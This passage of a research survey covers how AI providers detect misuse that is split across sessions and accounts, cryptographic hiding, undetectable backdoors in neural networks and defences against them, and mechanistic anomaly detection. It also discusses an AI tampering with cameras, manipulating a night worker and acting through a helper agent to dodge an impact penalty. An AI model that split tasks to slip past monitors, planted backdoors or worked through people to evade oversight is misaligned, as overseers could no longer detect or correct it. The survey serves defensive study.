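When the fragments are spread over separate conversations, a user ID can still connect them. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) starts from expert-written lists of the components that a given kind of attack needs. A language model reads the assistant's output in each session and marks which components it supplied. The system then merges the marks from all of a user's sessions and raises an alarm when they cover a set fraction of any list. Repeated components don't increase this coverage, and harmless sessions shouldn't either.

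On 336 test scenarios, checking each session separately found 44.6% of the attacks, while *Magnet* found 75.0%. A simpler method that judged a user's 20 most suspicious messages together found 72.0%, so most of the gain came from pooling messages, and the lists added only a little. Isak and Dressman tested only two kinds of harm. Their method can recognise only attacks that an expert has already broken down, and it does not link one person's multiple accounts.

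### Linking separate accounts

When requests come from different accounts, the detector has to infer which ones belong together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) introduced a monitor that looked for clusters of harmful requests across independent conversations, but divided tasks still often got past it. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a version that works on live traffic. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score, and the system groups requests that are similar in meaning, whichever account they came from. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together.

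The researchers split up cyberattack tasks, hid them in simulated traffic, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. With ten benign conversations for every harmful one, pooling caught 81–87% of attacks while interrupting 2.4–3.1% of benign conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% while interrupting a similar share. With a hundred benign conversations for every harmful one, pooling caught 66% of attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55%. Each interrupted 1.47% of benign conversations, or about 400 of 27,200, to find attacks made up of 272 harmful conversations.

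In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) asks what a provider could learn from the text of requests alone, without payment or network data. The provider is trying to detect distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The traffic comes from a public log of ChatGPT conversations. Khilar planted groups of 50 coordinated accounts, none of which sent an unusual number of requests.

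The most robust of Khilar's detectors measures how each account's topics differ from the previous month's traffic. It then ignores the size of each difference and looks for accounts that differ in the same direction. Fifty accounts form 1,225 pairs, so a resemblance too faint to notice in any one pair can be clear in the whole group. On 17 weeks of traffic not used in its design, the detector caught straightforward campaigns every week. It caught 50–96% of those in which half of each account's requests were ordinary, with false alarms in at most about 2% of weeks.

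But innocent people also act in groups. Students share homework, and companies run the same script from several accounts, so a campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than that week's most distinctive innocent group. Khilar simulated customers using three or ten accounts to test a model on a standard set of mathematics problems. One detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation.

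Khilar also gives a limit that applies to every test. Suppose an innocent group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks, and the provider tolerates false alarms in a fraction α of innocent weeks. No test can catch the campaign in more than α/π of weeks. If π is 10% and α is 1%, the limit is 10%. If the two groups behave even slightly differently, waiting helps. The average wait is about ln(1/α)/D weeks, where D measures how far a week with the campaign differs statistically from a week without it, so halving D doubles the wait.

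*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) reports a similar gain from repetition. In matched comparisons of manipulating accounts with clean ones, only 55.7% of the individual pieces of evidence pointed towards manipulation. After eight exposures, the summed evidence pointed to the manipulating account in 90.9% of pairs.

In Khilar's main tests, planted accounts made up 14–50% of the accounts examined. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector had both a low false-alarm rate and useful power, which is the same difficulty as with the 10,000 valves.

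The lists of suspects were also incomplete. In early tests, 94–100% of the accounts that one detector flagged were part of the campaign, but it found only 12–31% of the campaign's members. A removal test based on such a list could give the wrong result. If the grower knew of only 31 of the 100 valves on the water main, shutting those 31 would leave 69 open, and the grower would wrongly rule out the group as the cause.

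Other evidence can help identify accounts that the method would miss. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts from the start, the method recovered 96–100% of the total, although this test assumed that the investigator knew the campaign's size and could set the threshold perfectly. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a real case in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and the pattern emerged only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times. Anthropic connected the accounts through network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and, in some cases, evidence from other companies.

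Such evidence matters most when the requests themselves are genuine. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot, one of the three companies, forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six requests per account per day. Khilar points out that if such traffic follows the same pattern as ordinary users' traffic, no test based on the requests alone can separate the two.

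### Pooling between companies and its privacy cost

An operation can also divide its work among several AI companies, so that none of them has all the fragments. In one case Anthropic investigated, a network of fake dating apps used Claude to run the conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for paid workers, and a third model to make profile pictures. No single exchange with Claude showed the deception. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies. Reid and colleagues warn more generally of failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

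Companies have begun to share such evidence, within limits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement from March 2025 among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats such as known attackers and their methods, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, and the forum designed the arrangement to comply with antitrust law. The forum warns that companies will share less if they fear legal liability or regulatory penalties. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced in April 2026 that they would use the forum to share evidence of Chinese-linked industrial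 espionage.

Because sharing raw prompts would expose customers' private data, *BinaryShield* (2025) proposes sharing noisy fingerprints instead. When a service detects a suspicious prompt, it converts the text into a string of bits, flips some of them at random and sends out the result. Another service can then compare this fingerprint with those of its own suspicious prompts by counting the bits that differ. Flipping more bits protects privacy better but makes matches less reliable. The scheme also works poorly for divided tasks, because no service fingerprints a fragment that looks harmless to it.

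Even within one company, pooling requires a record of earlier requests. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, arguing that some attacks become visible only across multiple requests. Businesses that handle confidential data objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported the change in September 2026. By then, OpenAI had announced a system meant to monitor for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and outputs. Anthropic still calls for checks over "a retained window of usage data" for Claude Fable 5.2, which it designated for extra safeguards in November 2026. The practical dispute is over who holds this data and who can read it.

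### Whether a negligible contributor is a cause

Each valve that loads the pump has a small effect. If no valve ever prevents a failure, then when a failure occurs, the probability that a particular valve was a but-for cause of it is 0.01/0.50, or 2%. Philosophers have argued about a harder case, in which each contribution seems to make no difference.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and although no single turn makes a perceptible difference, the victim ends the day in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anybody's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm,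 even if it harms nobody by itself. In effect, he considered what would change if all the acts were removed together, rather than just one.

Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), denied that such cases exist. Suppose we ask a victim at the start and after every turn how much it hurts. The answer after the thousandth turn plainly differs from the answer at the start, so some turn must make a difference that the victim can report. Kagan concluded that these are threshold cases, like that of a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has some chance of triggering an order, and that chance is a reason not to buy.

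Julia Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that the victim's answer could change at some turn without that turn making the pain feel any worse. A victim who moves gradually from "mild" to "severe" has to switch words somewhere. But Kagan's opponents also need more than the victim's failure to notice a change, which is weak evidence that a turn had no effect. A turn that goes unnoticed on one occasion could still raise the chance of the answer "severe" from 50% to 51%, and it would take about 39,000 answers at each setting to detect the difference.

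Mark Budolfson raised a more practical objection to Kagan in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019). Real supply chains contain waste and spare stock, so the chance that one purchase changes production can be much smaller than the average effect per purchase suggests. Likewise, opening one more valve on the water main practically never matters when about 90 others are likely to be open. Kagan's argument therefore gives a contributor little reason to hold back when the total is almost certain to be far above the threshold.

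Nefsky offered a different answer in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017). She argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without being decisive, provided that, when the person acts, the outcome could still fail for lack of such acts. If the valves open one after another and stay open, the thirtieth helps to drain the main because too few might still open. By the time the eightieth opens, the main has already lost pressure, so that valve does not help. If a model records only which valves were open, the modified definition makes both valves part of a cause. To distinguish them, an investigator needs a record of the order in which they opened.

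## Secret sharing and hidden dependence

Each open valve on the water main pushed the total a little closer to the threshold, so its state carried some information about the harm. But a source can also split a command into parts that individually carry no information about it, even though together they determine it. Cryptographers call this secret sharing and call the parts shares.

### A command split into three signals

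Suppose three devices control the greenhouse vent, and the motor opens it when an odd number of them signal. Each night the management program wants the vent open (M = 1) or shut (M = 0). It tosses one coin to set the thermostat's signal and another to set the timer's. It then chooses the gateway's signal to make the total odd if M = 1 and even if M = 0. Each order can produce four patterns, all equally likely:

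| Order | Thermostat, timer, gateway |
|---|---|
| open (M = 1) | 100, 010, 001, 111 |
| shut (M = 0) | 000, 110, 101, 011 |

In each row, any two devices show each of the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 exactly once. An investigator who sees only two signals therefore learns nothing about the order, but all three together determine it.

An experiment over many nights can miss the connection too. Suppose the program is set to open the vent every night. The grower overrides the thermostat's signal on its way to the motor, forcing it on for some nights and off for others. The program chose the gateway's signal to fit the thermostat's original signal, which the forced one matches only half the time. The vent therefore opens on half the nights in both groups, and the average effect of "on" compared with "off" is zero. The grower would see the effect by comparing either group with nights without an override,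 when the vent always opened.

Replaying the night of the frost works better. If all three devices signalled, each is a but-for cause, as in the earlier parity example with five devices. But if only the thermostat signalled, removing the silent timer changes nothing, although making it signal would have kept the vent shut. Silence is as much a part of the command here as a signal is, so the investigator should test switching each device between signalling and silence, as well as removing it.

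### Why recorded data can mislead

Causal discovery programs are designed to infer, from recorded data alone, which variables affect which others. Many of them rely on the faithfulness assumption, which holds that variables are statistically independent only when the causal structure requires it, and never because influences cancel exactly. The three signals violate this assumption. Each affects the vent but is independent of the vent's state in the log, so a program that drops the link between any two independent variables will drop the links from all three devices to the vent. The usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence, does not apply when a source arranges the cancellation on purpose.

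The investigator could look at larger groups instead. Among 1,000 devices, a computer can check all of the about 166 million groups of three, but there are about 3 × 10²³ groups of ten, which is too many to check. The investigator also can't find the right ten by adding one device at a time, because nine of them look just as random as nine wrong ones.

If the records are perfect, algebra makes this search unnecessary. Each night gives one equation, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and slightly more than 1,000 varied nights are usually enough to identify the ten devices. This method fails when the records contain errors. If the log gives the wrong state for the vent on 10% of nights, the chance that 1,000 nights contain no error is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵. Computer scientists call the problem of identifying the devices despite such errors learning parities with noise. There are better methods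 than searching for a set of error-free nights, but no known algorithm solves the problem in time that grows only polynomially with the number of devices, and some cryptography relies on the problem being hard.

The problem becomes easy again if the investigator can intervene. Reversing a device's signal changes the vent's state exactly when the device is one of the ten. Suppose each replay gives the wrong state 10% of the time. A comparison of two replays, one with the signal reversed, is then wrong 18% of the time. If the investigator makes 35 such comparisons for each of the 1,000 devices and takes the majority result, this requires 70,000 replays and has less than a 1% chance of misclassifying any device.

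### Shamir's threshold scheme

Replay finds the three signals because each one is necessary. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a scheme that divides a secret into n shares. Any t of them recover the secret and fewer than t reveal nothing about it, so no single share is necessary when t is less than n.

Take the secret 7, with five shares of which any three are enough. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Whoever creates the shares picks two coefficients at random from 0 to 10, here 3 and 2, and forms the polynomial

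f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

The secret is f(0), and the shares are the values of f at x = 1 to 5. These are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72, which leave remainders of 1, 10, 1, 7 and 6 when divided by 11.

Three points determine a polynomial of this form, just as two points determine a straight line. From the first three shares,

f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 3 − 30 + 1 = −26

and adding 33, a multiple of 11, gives 7. If the first two shares are missing, the other three still work:

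f(0) = 10f(3) − 15f(4) + 6f(5) = 10 − 105 + 36 = −59

and adding 66 again gives 7.

Now suppose an investigator has only the first two shares, 1 and 10. For any secret s from 0 to 10, exactly one polynomial of this form starts at s and produces those two shares:

s + (8 + 4s)x + (4 + 6s)x²

With s = 7 this is the real polynomial. With s = 0 it is 8x + 4x², which gives 12 and 32, and these also leave remainders of 1 and 10. For each possible secret, exactly one of the 121 equally likely pairs of coefficients produces the investigator's shares. The shares are therefore equally probable under every secret and give no evidence about which one is real. The same is true of any two shares, even if the investigator has unlimited computing power.

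Removals work as they did under the three-of-five rule. Removing one or two shares changes nothing, but removing three leaves the receiver to guess, with a 1 in 11 chance of being right. The blocking set therefore has n − t + 1 = 3 members. The three-signal parity is the special case where t = n, so its blocking set has one member.

| Arrangement | Does one part reveal the command? | Does removing one part stop it? | Size of blocking set |
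|---|---|---|---|
| five copies of the command | yes | no | 5 |
| parity of three signals | no | yes | 1 |
| Shamir's scheme, three of five | no | no | 3 |

Observing the parts or removing just one therefore doesn't expose threshold sharing. Altering a share can still change the result. If the receiver uses the first three shares, changing the first from 1 to 2 changes the result from 7 to 10. However, a receiver that checks all five shares against each other can correct one wrong share, so the investigator would have to alter at least two.

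### Where the shares come together

The motor can't act on the numbers 1, 10 and 1, so something must collect at least three shares and compute the secret from them before the vent opens. If only one component does this, it is a but-for cause of the opening. It also outputs the command in readable form, and a record of its inputs identifies the channels that carried the shares. An investigator who can't interpret the shares can therefore start at the motor and trace the command back to that component.

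This approach has limits. If several components can each combine the shares, the investigator faces ordinary redundancy again. Sometimes the shares are combined only in the physical outcome. For example, a staircase light with a switch on each floor computes the parity of the two switches, and no part of the circuit holds a separate message to read. Agents may also secretly pass shares to each other inside ordinary-looking messages. The shares may also be combined inside a trained neural network, where an investigator can inspect every number without knowing what the numbers do.

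### What a finished model can hide

Two of Shamir's shares contain no information about the secret. A neural network might instead have what cryptographers call computational hiding, where all the information an investigator needs is present but would take impossibly long to extract.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies hidden dependence in classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application.

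Their theorems rule out two kinds of test. The first theorem applies to any classifier when the bank can only submit inputs and read the answers. If secure digital signatures exist, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The second applies to two particular training methods for simple networks, and holds even when the bank can see every weight and all the training data. If certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

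The theorems mean that no efficient inspection method can be guaranteed to find every backdoor, though they do not show that every backdoor in every network is undetectable. They also do not settle what an investigator can learn after someone has used the backdoor. If the bank has both the original application and the altered one, it can replay them and see the decision change. This would not prove that anyone had planted a backdoor, because ordinary classifiers also change their answers after tiny, carefully chosen changes to the input.

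Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to deeper networks and to investigators with unlimited computing power. Their networks take whole-number inputs and begin with a fixed layer of random weights that compresses n numbers into m. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The backdoor is a secret pattern that its owner can add to any input, such as an image, to make a different input that produces almost the same output. The probability distributions of backdoored and honest models differ by only about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, and no test can tell the models apart with a larger advantage.

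Honest networks of this kind nearly always contain such patterns too, although nobody can find them efficiently, so discovering one would not prove that the trainer planted it. In small tests, the planted pattern changed the output hundreds of millions of times less than the best alternatives found by three search methods, but the statistical guarantee does not cover backdoors that strong. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the key can efficiently produce stronger effects than the backdoor does.

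Attackers cannot achieve this kind of hiding just by adding bad examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors where the model learns the rule for recognising a trigger only from the labels on training examples. Because the attacker's training procedure produces a model that reacts to the right inputs, an investigator with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, as noisy parities seem to be, the attacker's training cannot install it either.

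Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the investigator's reconstruction improved together. When the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance. But the investigator needs full access to the model and many labelled triggers, and after an incident may have only one trigger. The result also doesn't apply to attackers who write the weights directly or control the random numbers used in training.

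### Removing hidden behaviour without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its method to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any. The paper credits the comparison to Or Zamir, one of the researchers behind the 2022 theorems. The method builds on an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, you pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. Each of the three calls is wrong at most about 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and you don't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

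The same idea can clean a whole model if the true answers have a suitable structure. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true answers are close to a function in which every parity that appears has a substantial weight. A model that is accurate on average must then contain those parities, whatever an attacker did to it on rare inputs. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds them by querying the model on chosen inputs, much as the grower found the ten devices by reversing signals. The defender then re-estimates their weights from trusted data and builds a new model that no longer depends on the attacker's choices.

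A less demanding method corrects one answer at a time when the true answers are close to a linear function. To check an input, it picks two random points on a line through that input, queries the model at both, and extrapolates to the input. It repeats this several times and takes the median. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, n, and the method needs no new labelled data. But in its basic form, it can multiply the model's errors by about 20n.

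Other defences are less dependable. The 2022 study proposed adding random noise to the input, which requires a known limit on how much the attacker changes it. The 2024 study notes that an attacker can also corrupt every answer near a chosen input, so averaging over nearby points only averages corrupted answers. The 2022 study also showed that a backdoor can survive further training.

The bank can check the model's average accuracy on a sample of loans, but it must generally assume that the true pattern of repayment has the structure this kind of cleaning requires. Cleaning also does not show whether the original model had a backdoor. An investigator could run the disputed application through the original and cleaned models as a removal test, but their outputs might differ only because of ordinary errors.

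### Checking one suspicious input

After an incident, investigators often have the input that preceded the harm, which gives them an advantage over someone inspecting a model in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes this situation as a game. An attacker chooses a function f and then receives a randomly selected trigger input. The attacker creates an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

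With unlimited computing power, the lowest error probability the defender can achieve is ε times the VC dimension of the class of functions, up to a constant factor, and never more than one half. The VC dimension measures the class's flexibility as the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender learns from many small samples of the function's answers, uses each sample to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the actual answer, the input is probably a trigger.

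A defender with limited computing power can still win whenever the functions are efficiently learnable, and in some cases even when they are not. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, checking takes no longer than running the tree once. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. The positive results also require the trigger to be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was which.

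### Whether different mechanisms can always be told apart

Even without a deliberate attacker, an investigator might be unable to tell which of two mechanisms produced an outcome. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), raised this problem in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* He was concerned about an AI system that chooses actions by predicting what sensors will show. Such a system might protect people, or it might tamper with the cameras to make people look safe. He asked whether an efficient algorithm can always tell which mechanism produced a good-looking prediction when either could have.

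His best candidate for a difficult case comes from testing whether a number n is prime. The Fermat test picks a random number a below n, computes aⁿ, and passes n if the remainder after division by n is a. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for most choices of a, but Carmichael numbers pass for every choice. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. A prime passes more simply because its only prime factor is itself.

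Better tests, such as Rabin–Miller, can distinguish primes from composites that pass the Fermat test. Rabin–Miller looks at square roots of 1. Modulo 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 and 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so 67 is a square root of 1. Modulo a prime, only 1 and −1 are square roots of 1, so 561 is not prime. However, Christiano saw no automatic way to get from the Fermat test to a better one, and mathematicians lacked such tests until the 1970s. Similarly, an AI system could learn the equivalent of the Fermat test when nobody has the equivalent of Rabin–Miller.

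Christiano knew of no pair of clearly different mechanisms that people could not efficiently tell apart. But he gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He argued that a claim about every possible computation would have consequences across mathematics, and that the lack of counterexamples is weak evidence as long as "distinct mechanism" has no exact definition. If the claim is false, studying a model's internals may not help, because there may be no efficient test to find.

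### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC had hoped to build on this kind of distinction with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would look for an unusual cause behind a normal-looking outcome. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts what cameras will show as they watch a diamond in a vault. Researchers first explain why the diamond keeps appearing in a set of cases where nobody has tampered with anything, then check whether the same explanation applies in a new case. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames, the picture stays the same but the explanation no longer applies.

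Simple anomaly detectors have had uneven results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested detectors on models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. The detectors learned what a model's internal activity looked like on easy, trusted questions, then had to spot the faulty rule on harder ones. No detector worked for every model and task. Some worked well on arithmetic, but on other subjects the average scores for one of the two models were all below 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and many were close to chance.

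ARC treated mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner" by 2026, according to an overview by one of its researchers. Nobody had yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC was concentrating instead on analysing a model's weights to estimate how often it would behave catastrophically, rather than waiting for examples. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation of a network could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people, since an algorithm would use it. An investigator might therefore get a reliable estimate without an account that a court could follow.

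The 2026 overview also warns against analysing a network one neuron at a time, because deception could arise from how the parts interact. The three greenhouse signals are a small example, since each looks random on its own. ARC's researchers have estimated the average output of some networks with random weights more efficiently than random sampling can. Trained or deliberately designed networks remain an open problem, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) suggests that analysing them will probably require access to the training or design process.

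Cryptography gives another reason to watch training. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does. If someone could scramble a model's weights this way, inspecting the finished model would be hopeless, so ARC plans to record each new structure as training adds it. But the backdoors of Bogdanov and colleagues use the same training steps and data as honest training, and differ only in the source of the random numbers in the first layer. A record of training would have to include where those numbers came from. For the similar backdoors of 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest.

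## Acting through people and other agents

A person can be the component that carries out a source's command. Suppose the management program has lost its connection to the greenhouse vent. At 1 a.m. it texts Rosa, the night worker, that humidity is dangerously high and the vent needs to be open. Rosa cranks it open, and the frost kills the crop.

If Rosa would have left the vent alone without the text, removing either the text or her act keeps the vent shut, so each is a but-for cause with a removal effect of 1. The removal test does not rank the two causes, but people usually do, because Rosa could have refused, checked a thermometer or phoned the grower. A free and informed choice seems to move responsibility onto the person who makes it, and courts have rules about when it does. But Rosa relied on the text for her information, so if it was misleading, her choice was not fully informed.

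Rosa is also the last cause before the harm and the easiest to see. A camera shows her at the crank, while the text is one of hundreds that the program sent that week. An investigator who works backwards from the dead crop reaches her first and may stop there, having found a but-for cause.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, despite having little control over it. One example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude stalled the plane. The crash would not have happened without their errors, which is partly why it is so easy to blame them. In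 Elish's account, no one has to plan this, but a source that chooses its intermediaries gets the same protection on purpose.

If the source is persistent, the person who acts may not even be decisive. Suppose the program has ten workers' numbers and texts them one at a time until somebody opens the vent, and each worker has an independent 30% chance of complying. The chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If Rosa, who was third on the list, had refused, the program would have had seven more people to try and a 92% chance of success, so her removal effect is only about 0.08. This is standby redundancy with people as the spares, so her act is still an actual cause, as the timer's signal was.

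### What can replace a replay

The investigator needs to know whether Rosa would have opened the vent without the text. With a software agent, the investigator could replay the night with and without the message, but that test won't work on Rosa because she remembers what happened next. The investigator can ask her, but she has an obvious reason to blame the text, and she may not know the answer.

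The best substitute is an experiment that was already running. The grower could set up the messaging system to withhold a random share of the program's texts and record what the workers do. Suppose the workers open the vent on 30% of nights when the text goes out and on 20% of comparable nights when the system withholds it. The text then raises the chance that they open the vent by ten percentage points on average. By the formula used for the irrigation valves, detecting that difference takes about 290 nights in each arm. If the true rates were 21% and 20%, it would take about 25,600 nights in each arm.

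The same figures limit what anyone can conclude about Rosa. Out of 100 nights with a text, workers open the vent on 30. At most 20 of those openings would have happened anyway, so at least 10 needed the text. If a worker received the text and opened the vent, the probability that the text was a but-for cause is therefore at least one third. It could be higher, because some texts may have put off workers who would otherwise have opened the vent, in which case more than 10 of the 30 openings needed the text. If texts never put anyone off, the probability is exactly one third.

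Random withholding has to be in place before the incident, and if most of the warnings are useful, it makes some workers miss useful ones. A worker whose text the system withheld may also hear the news from a colleague, which makes the text look less effective than it is. The most serious limit is that the experiment measures the average effect of routine messages. If the program wrote Rosa a text unlike any it had sent before, that average is little help in estimating the text's effect on her.

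If no messages were withheld at random, the investigator can compare people who received messages with people who did not. But the source chose the recipients, perhaps because they were already likely to comply. For example, recipients might now open vents on 30% of humid nights and other workers on 10%, an apparent effect of 20 points. If recipients already did so on 25% of humid nights before the messages began, and the others on 10%, the messages account for only five of those points. This method of comparing the change in each group, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the messages. The assumption fails if the source picks people just as they are becoming more willing to act.

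### Several routes to the same person

A source may reach one person in more than one way. Suppose the program also raised the humidity reading on the dashboard that Rosa checks during her rounds, and that experiments with many workers give these chances of opening the vent:

| | Accurate dashboard | Altered dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 5% | 15% |
| Text | 25% | 65% |

Together the two routes raise the chance by 60 points, from 5% to 65%. A path-specific effect is the change that comes from switching off the source's influence along one route while leaving the others as they were. Stopping the text but leaving the dashboard altered lowers the chance from 65% to 15%, an effect of 50 points. Correcting the dashboard but sending the text lowers it to 25%, an effect of 40 points. These effects add up to 90 points, more than the total, because each message makes the other more believable.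 If the investigator instead starts with neither route active and adds one at a time, the text adds only 20 points and the dashboard 10. Two experts could therefore testify that the text raised the chance by 50 points and by 20 points, and both be right, so each should state whether the comparison assumes an altered dashboard.

Even a perfect experiment cannot measure some path-specific effects without further assumptions about how people would behave in combinations of conditions that never occur. Suppose the text makes Rosa anxious, and her anxiety makes her more likely both to open the vent herself and to phone the foreman, who might open it. Isolating the route through the foreman would require her to be anxious when deciding whether to phone and calm when deciding whether to open the vent. Causal theorists call a variable like her anxiety a recanting witness.

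### Turner's dilemma

Designers face the same problem when they try to prevent a system from causing harm. An impact measure penalizes a system for how much it changes the world. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner pointed out that such a penalty has to account for other people's effects somehow, and that both obvious ways of doing so go wrong.

Suppose the management program loses points for any change in the greenhouse, whoever makes it. It then has an incentive to lock Rosa out so that she can't change anything. Turner called this clinginess. If the penalty can instead identify other agents and excuses their changes, the program has an incentive to get Rosa to open the vent for it. Turner took this dilemma as strong evidence that no simple concept of impact existed.

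He later changed his mind and proposed to stop counting effects on the world. He would instead penalise an action for changing the system's own ability to achieve a wide range of goals, compared with doing nothing at that point. Whatever Rosa would do anyway happens whether or not the program acts, so the program gains nothing by restraining her. If its text changes what it could later achieve, the change counts against it even though Rosa turned the crank. But the system's abilities are only a stand-in for ours, so if a crop died and the program's options stayed the same, the penalty would be small.

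Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a more specific objection in 2020. A system could build a second agent that shares its goal. The second agent would do the work and keep the first one's abilities close to what they would otherwise have been. Because the penalty measures only the first agent's abilities, the system would again have a reason to act through another agent.

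The comparison with doing nothing is still the part of Turner's proposal most useful to an investigator. It lets the investigator attribute Rosa's act to the program to the extent that she would not have acted without it, rather than attributing everything she did to the program or excusing the program because she acted last. This again depends on what Rosa would have done, which is easier to calculate in a designer's model than to discover about a real night worker.

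### Making an innocent party decisive

A source can also make someone else's ordinary conduct a true but-for cause. Zhixu Du and Yiran Chen, who designed *AUDITA*, describe two ways to do this. In their system, each party signs its messages and cites the earlier messages each one responds to.

The first way is to make the harmful act depend on something the victim does. Suppose Rosa's job includes filing a "rounds complete" report at 2 a.m., and the program, its connection now repaired, follows a private rule. It opens the vent only if the report arrives, and cites the report as its reason. Deleting the report from a replay saves the crop every time, so the report has a removal effect of 1, even though the replay is accurate and nobody forged anything.

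The second way leaves even less to find. Suppose a contractor has wrongly left the vent unlocked, so any test signal will open it. Rosa's duties include sending a test signal at 2 a.m., and the program normally sends one too. On the night of the frost, the program does not send its signal.

| | Rosa sends her signal | Rosa does not |
|---|---|---|
| Program sends its usual signal | crop dies | crop dies |
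| Program stays silent | crop dies (what happened) | crop survives |

If the program had sent its usual signal, the crop would have died whatever Rosa did. The program's silence made the outcome depend on her signal, but it did not cause the loss, because the crop would have died anyway. An investigator who traces the messages back from the vent will never find the silence.

*AUDITA* ran software versions of both attacks in 600 simulated incidents in a robot facility, where one robot's speed or route led to a near-collision with a person. In all 600, the victim's causal involvement rose to the maximum of 1.0 and its culpability stayed at 0. The system finds a party culpable only if the party was a cause and its own signed conduct broke a duty registered for it. Rosa filed her report as required, so no other party's actions can make the system find her culpable.

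The designers acknowledge that that zero follows from the definition of culpability, and they derived the attacks from their own theorems. The 600 runs therefore check that the software matches the theory. They are weak evidence about attackers who use other attacks.

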